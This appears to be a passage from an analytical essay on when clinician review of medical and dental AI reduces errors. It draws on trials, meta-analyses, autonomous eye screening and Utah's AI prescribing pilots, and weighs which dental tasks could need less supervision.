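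In a general medicine study, *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Directly following a model's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

Rattan writes that as AI improves, clinicians may become slower, less consistent and more prone to error than the software, so a human check would add errors to an otherwise reliable system. The question would then be whether to redesign the process, rather than whether to keep a human in it. He expects dentists to move from verifying outputs to interpreting them for patients, and then to enabling more autonomous systems.

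But Rattan doesn't think dentists should supervise AI less yet. He describes current AI as fragile, opaque and vulnerable to biased training data, and says dentists can't delegate consent or a conversation about uncertain outcomes. His evidence that AI already matches dentists at finding decay is weak, since he cites only a general review of AI in medicine.

### When review reduces errors

A short formula shows when Rattan's reversal would happen. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and r the chance that they overturn a right one. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is

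e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

The first part is the errors the reviewer leaves in, and the second is the errors they add. Review reduces the total when

ec > (1 − e)r, or e > r ÷ (r + c)

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, assuming the reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones (c = 0.5) and overturns 2% of the right ones (r = 0.02).

| AI's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Right outputs overturned | Wrong after review |
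|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 (6.8%) |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 (4.4%) |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 (3.0%) |

The same reviewer helps when the AI is wrong 10% of the time but does harm when it is wrong 2% of the time. The break-even error rate is about 3.8%.

These values of c and r are illustrative, and both can change. If the software improves until only the most difficult errors remain, c may fall, because those errors are harder to spot and the dentist has less reason to look for them. Requiring a visible reason to overturn an output could lower r.

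The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose review prevents three unnecessary fillings but causes the dentist to dismiss ten correct marks on early decay. There are seven more errors, but if an unnecessary filling does four times as much harm as a missed early lesion, the patients are still better off, because 3 × 4 is more than 10.

Current decay-detection software seems to make enough errors for a dentist's review to help. In Amsterdam, the software alone made 70 errors on 369 surfaces (19%), counting both misses and false marks. General dentists using it made 62 errors, but the same dentists made 60 without it.

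### AI alone against people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, across many fields, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

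When people were better than the AI at the task, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows how much the reviewer matters. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying photos of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they overturned more of its right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

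The 2024 analysis covers mostly older AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the analysis's studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because choosing the better performer after seeing the scores favours whichever was lucky. A practice has to choose beforehand.

An update with newer systems found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies had tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

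#### Medical studies

Several trials with doctors show a similar gap. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed written cases. In half of the trial's design, they saw GPT-5's suggestions after answering and could then revise their answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the GPT-4 trial described earlier, reports the AI's score on its own as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. Neither figure was significantly higher than the score of the doctors using the AI.

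| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, difficult cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, general medicine | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, 53 participants had access to GPT-5 and 44 didn't. Its wrong suggestions rarely caused errors, changing only one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one. More often, participants failed to use its correct suggestions. They switched in only 85 of the 178 cases where their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right.

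The doctors in the trial by Wu and colleagues also left out much of the AI's good advice. The 101 US physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but scored lower than many AI systems did alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have outscored both their actual AI-assisted plans and the AI systems alone. The doctors and the AI evidently missed different things, so the doctors' own ideas were still useful.

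Not every study finds that adding a doctor worsens the AI's results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone, although the uncertainty range was wide.

Hospital records show that reviewers differ widely in how often they reject AI findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or stopped checking. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Unless their patients were very different, some were rejecting real clots or accepting false ones, but the records don't show which.

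One way to address the problem is to divide the cases between AI and clinicians. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard proposes that AI should read the scans it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. His team had found that AI outperformed most of 227 radiologists on chest X-rays, but showing them its output didn't improve their average accuracy. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also links dividing the work to better results, but can't show that the division caused them.

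### AI that already acts alone

Diabetic eye screening is the best-known example of autonomous medical AI. Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, and early treatment can save their sight. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to check for this damage in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with it. A trained staff member photographs the retina in an ordinary doctor's office. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

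The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software found about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others, both above minimums the researchers had set in advance. Missing about one case in eight is easier to accept when many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination and those the software clears are due another test in a year. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that clinic workflow, surroundings and staff roles also affect how well this kind of software performs.

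Utah's first pilot of AI prescribing, which began in December 2025, lets software from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can renew prescriptions without a doctor's review and pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

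Even 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, by the 3/n rule described earlier. Doctronic reports that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but these were urgent care cases, not renewals, and the company did the review itself.

The pilot has moved more slowly than planned. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to stop the pilot, and the board's head said they had learned of it from the news. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

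A second company, Nolla Health, began offering new prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026, limited to eight creams and other treatments for the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how supervision shrinks in stages:

| Stage | What the physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
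| Next 400 patients | Every prescription, within a week or so afterwards |
| After that | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

By the last stage, the physician will see only about a tenth of any errors, and the patient will already have the medicine. This is a reasonable risk for a cream that may cause redness or peeling, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for a drug that can cause serious harm after one dose.

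Utah approved two more pilots in October. August AI is allowed to renew existing prescriptions for stable adults but not to start a drug or change a dose, and Expect Fitness is allowed to plan pelvic floor exercises, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Clinicians review the output of both at first. None of the Utah pilots seems to have published results on patients' health, so although they show how a state can phase out review, it isn't yet clear whether doing so is safe.

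### What made autonomy workable

The eye software decides only whether a person needs to see a specialist. It doesn't choose a treatment or look for every eye disease. Because its task is so narrow, it can be tested on the same decision it will make in practice.

The developers also fixed the threshold and tested the software at that setting in the kind of clinic where staff would use it. If someone later changes the threshold, the camera or the type of patient, the trial no longer shows how often the software will be wrong.

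Positive results go to a clinician, so a false alarm normally leads to an extra appointment, not unnecessary treatment. Software also needs a safe response to images it can't read. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that medical AI should abstain from doubtful cases and send them to an expert. In autonomous screening, an unreadable photograph should therefore lead to another photograph or a referral, never a negative result.

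Finally, the company behind the eye software accepts liability for the software's diagnoses, and Doctronic has liability insurance. Without these arrangements, a clinic could be blamed for a decision that none of its staff had made.

The Utah prescribing pilots meet these conditions less fully. Their drug lists are narrow, but they issue treatments rather than referrals, so their safety depends more on choosing drugs that do little harm when the software is wrong.

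### Three dental tasks

The table applies the same conditions to dentistry.

| Condition | Screening photographs where there is no dentist | Clearing normal X-rays | Planning fillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Yes, if it only asks who needs a dentist | Only if "normal" covers everything a dentist would look for | No |
| Tested threshold | Needs testing with local cameras and patients | No published test seems to exist | No published test seems to exist |
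| Positives go to a clinician | Yes, if patients can reach one | Yes | No, the output is itself a treatment plan |
| Assigned liability | The programme or company would have to accept it | The company or practice would have to accept it | Hard to separate from the dentist who drills |

#### Screening photographs

Photographs are the most promising of the three, because the alternative may be no screening. Suppose a health worker photographs the teeth of 1,000 children, 300 of whom have decay. Iglesias-Pérez and colleagues cite a review in which AI detected early childhood decay with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 81%. At those rates, the software would refer 240 children with decay and 133 without it. A visiting dentist could examine 373 children instead of 1,000, and nearly two-thirds of them would have decay.

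The software would also miss 60 children, so a negative result should come with a date for the next check and advice to seek help for pain or swelling. Cheaper cameras could make the results worse. In another review the authors cite, a combined measure of sensitivity and positive predictive value ranged from 42.8% to 80% for smartphones and from 78.8% to 87.6% for cameras designed for use in the mouth. Photographs from any camera also miss most early decay between teeth.

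#### Clearing normal X-rays

Here the software would clear a patient if it marked nothing, and a dentist would read everyone else's X-rays. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with 28 visible surfaces each, and 200 of the patients have decay on one surface. The table uses two pairs of rates quoted earlier, Overjet's from its FDA test and the pooled figures from 21 studies, and treats errors as independent.

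| Sensitivity and specificity | Healthy patients cleared (of 800) | Patients with decay cleared (of 200) | Patients left for the dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.6% and 99.1% | 621 | 37 | 342 |
| 94% and 91% | 57 | 1 | 942 |

The first setting saves the dentist about two-thirds of the reading but sends away 37 people with decay, while the second misses almost nobody and saves almost no time. Errors tend to cluster in some patients, so the real numbers would differ, but the trade-off would remain.

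Dentists would also miss some of the 200, so a fair test would compare their misses with the software's on the same patients. Early decay that is missed can usually be caught in time on the next X-ray. The larger obstacle to less supervision is that decay software checks only for decay, so a dentist would still have to look at every X-ray for everything else.

#### Planning fillings

Planning fillings is the task least suited to autonomy, because an X-ray can't replace the examination or the patient's choice. Autonomy would also save little time, because a dentist normally has to be there to place the filling and can examine the tooth first.

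### Replies to the case for autonomy

The argument from access is strong where there is no dentist, but it doesn't justify dropping review in a practice that has one. There are also options between full review and none, such as having a dentist in another city read the photographs a few days later. Screening helps only if treatment follows, which is far from certain. Iglesias-Pérez and colleagues cite an overview of 30 systematic reviews of remote dental care, only one of which directly examined whether such care reduced inequality.

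The medical trials also understate what a reviewer can add. In most of them, the doctor and the AI worked from the same written case, so the doctor had no extra information to help catch an error. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that such tidy cases can't show whether AI should replace clinicians in practice. A dentist who only looks at the same X-ray again is in much the same position, but examining the patient provides new evidence, which should raise the chance of correcting a wrong output.

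Irreversible treatment calls for more caution than screening or reversible treatment. A patient can stop using an acne cream, and someone wrongly referred loses an afternoon, but drilling permanently removes part of a tooth. Even if software became so accurate that routine review added more errors than it prevented, examining every tooth before drilling could still be worthwhile because it prevents the most harmful errors.

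Gitau considers it unresolved whether the clinician, the developer or the institution should be accountable when AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient. If the company is liable, as in eye screening, the patient at least knows whom to claim against. But the patient first has to find out that something went wrong. If software clears an X-ray and the missed decay reaches the pulp two years later, the patient and the company may not connect the damage to the earlier reading unless someone keeps the image and checks a sample of the cases that no dentist saw.
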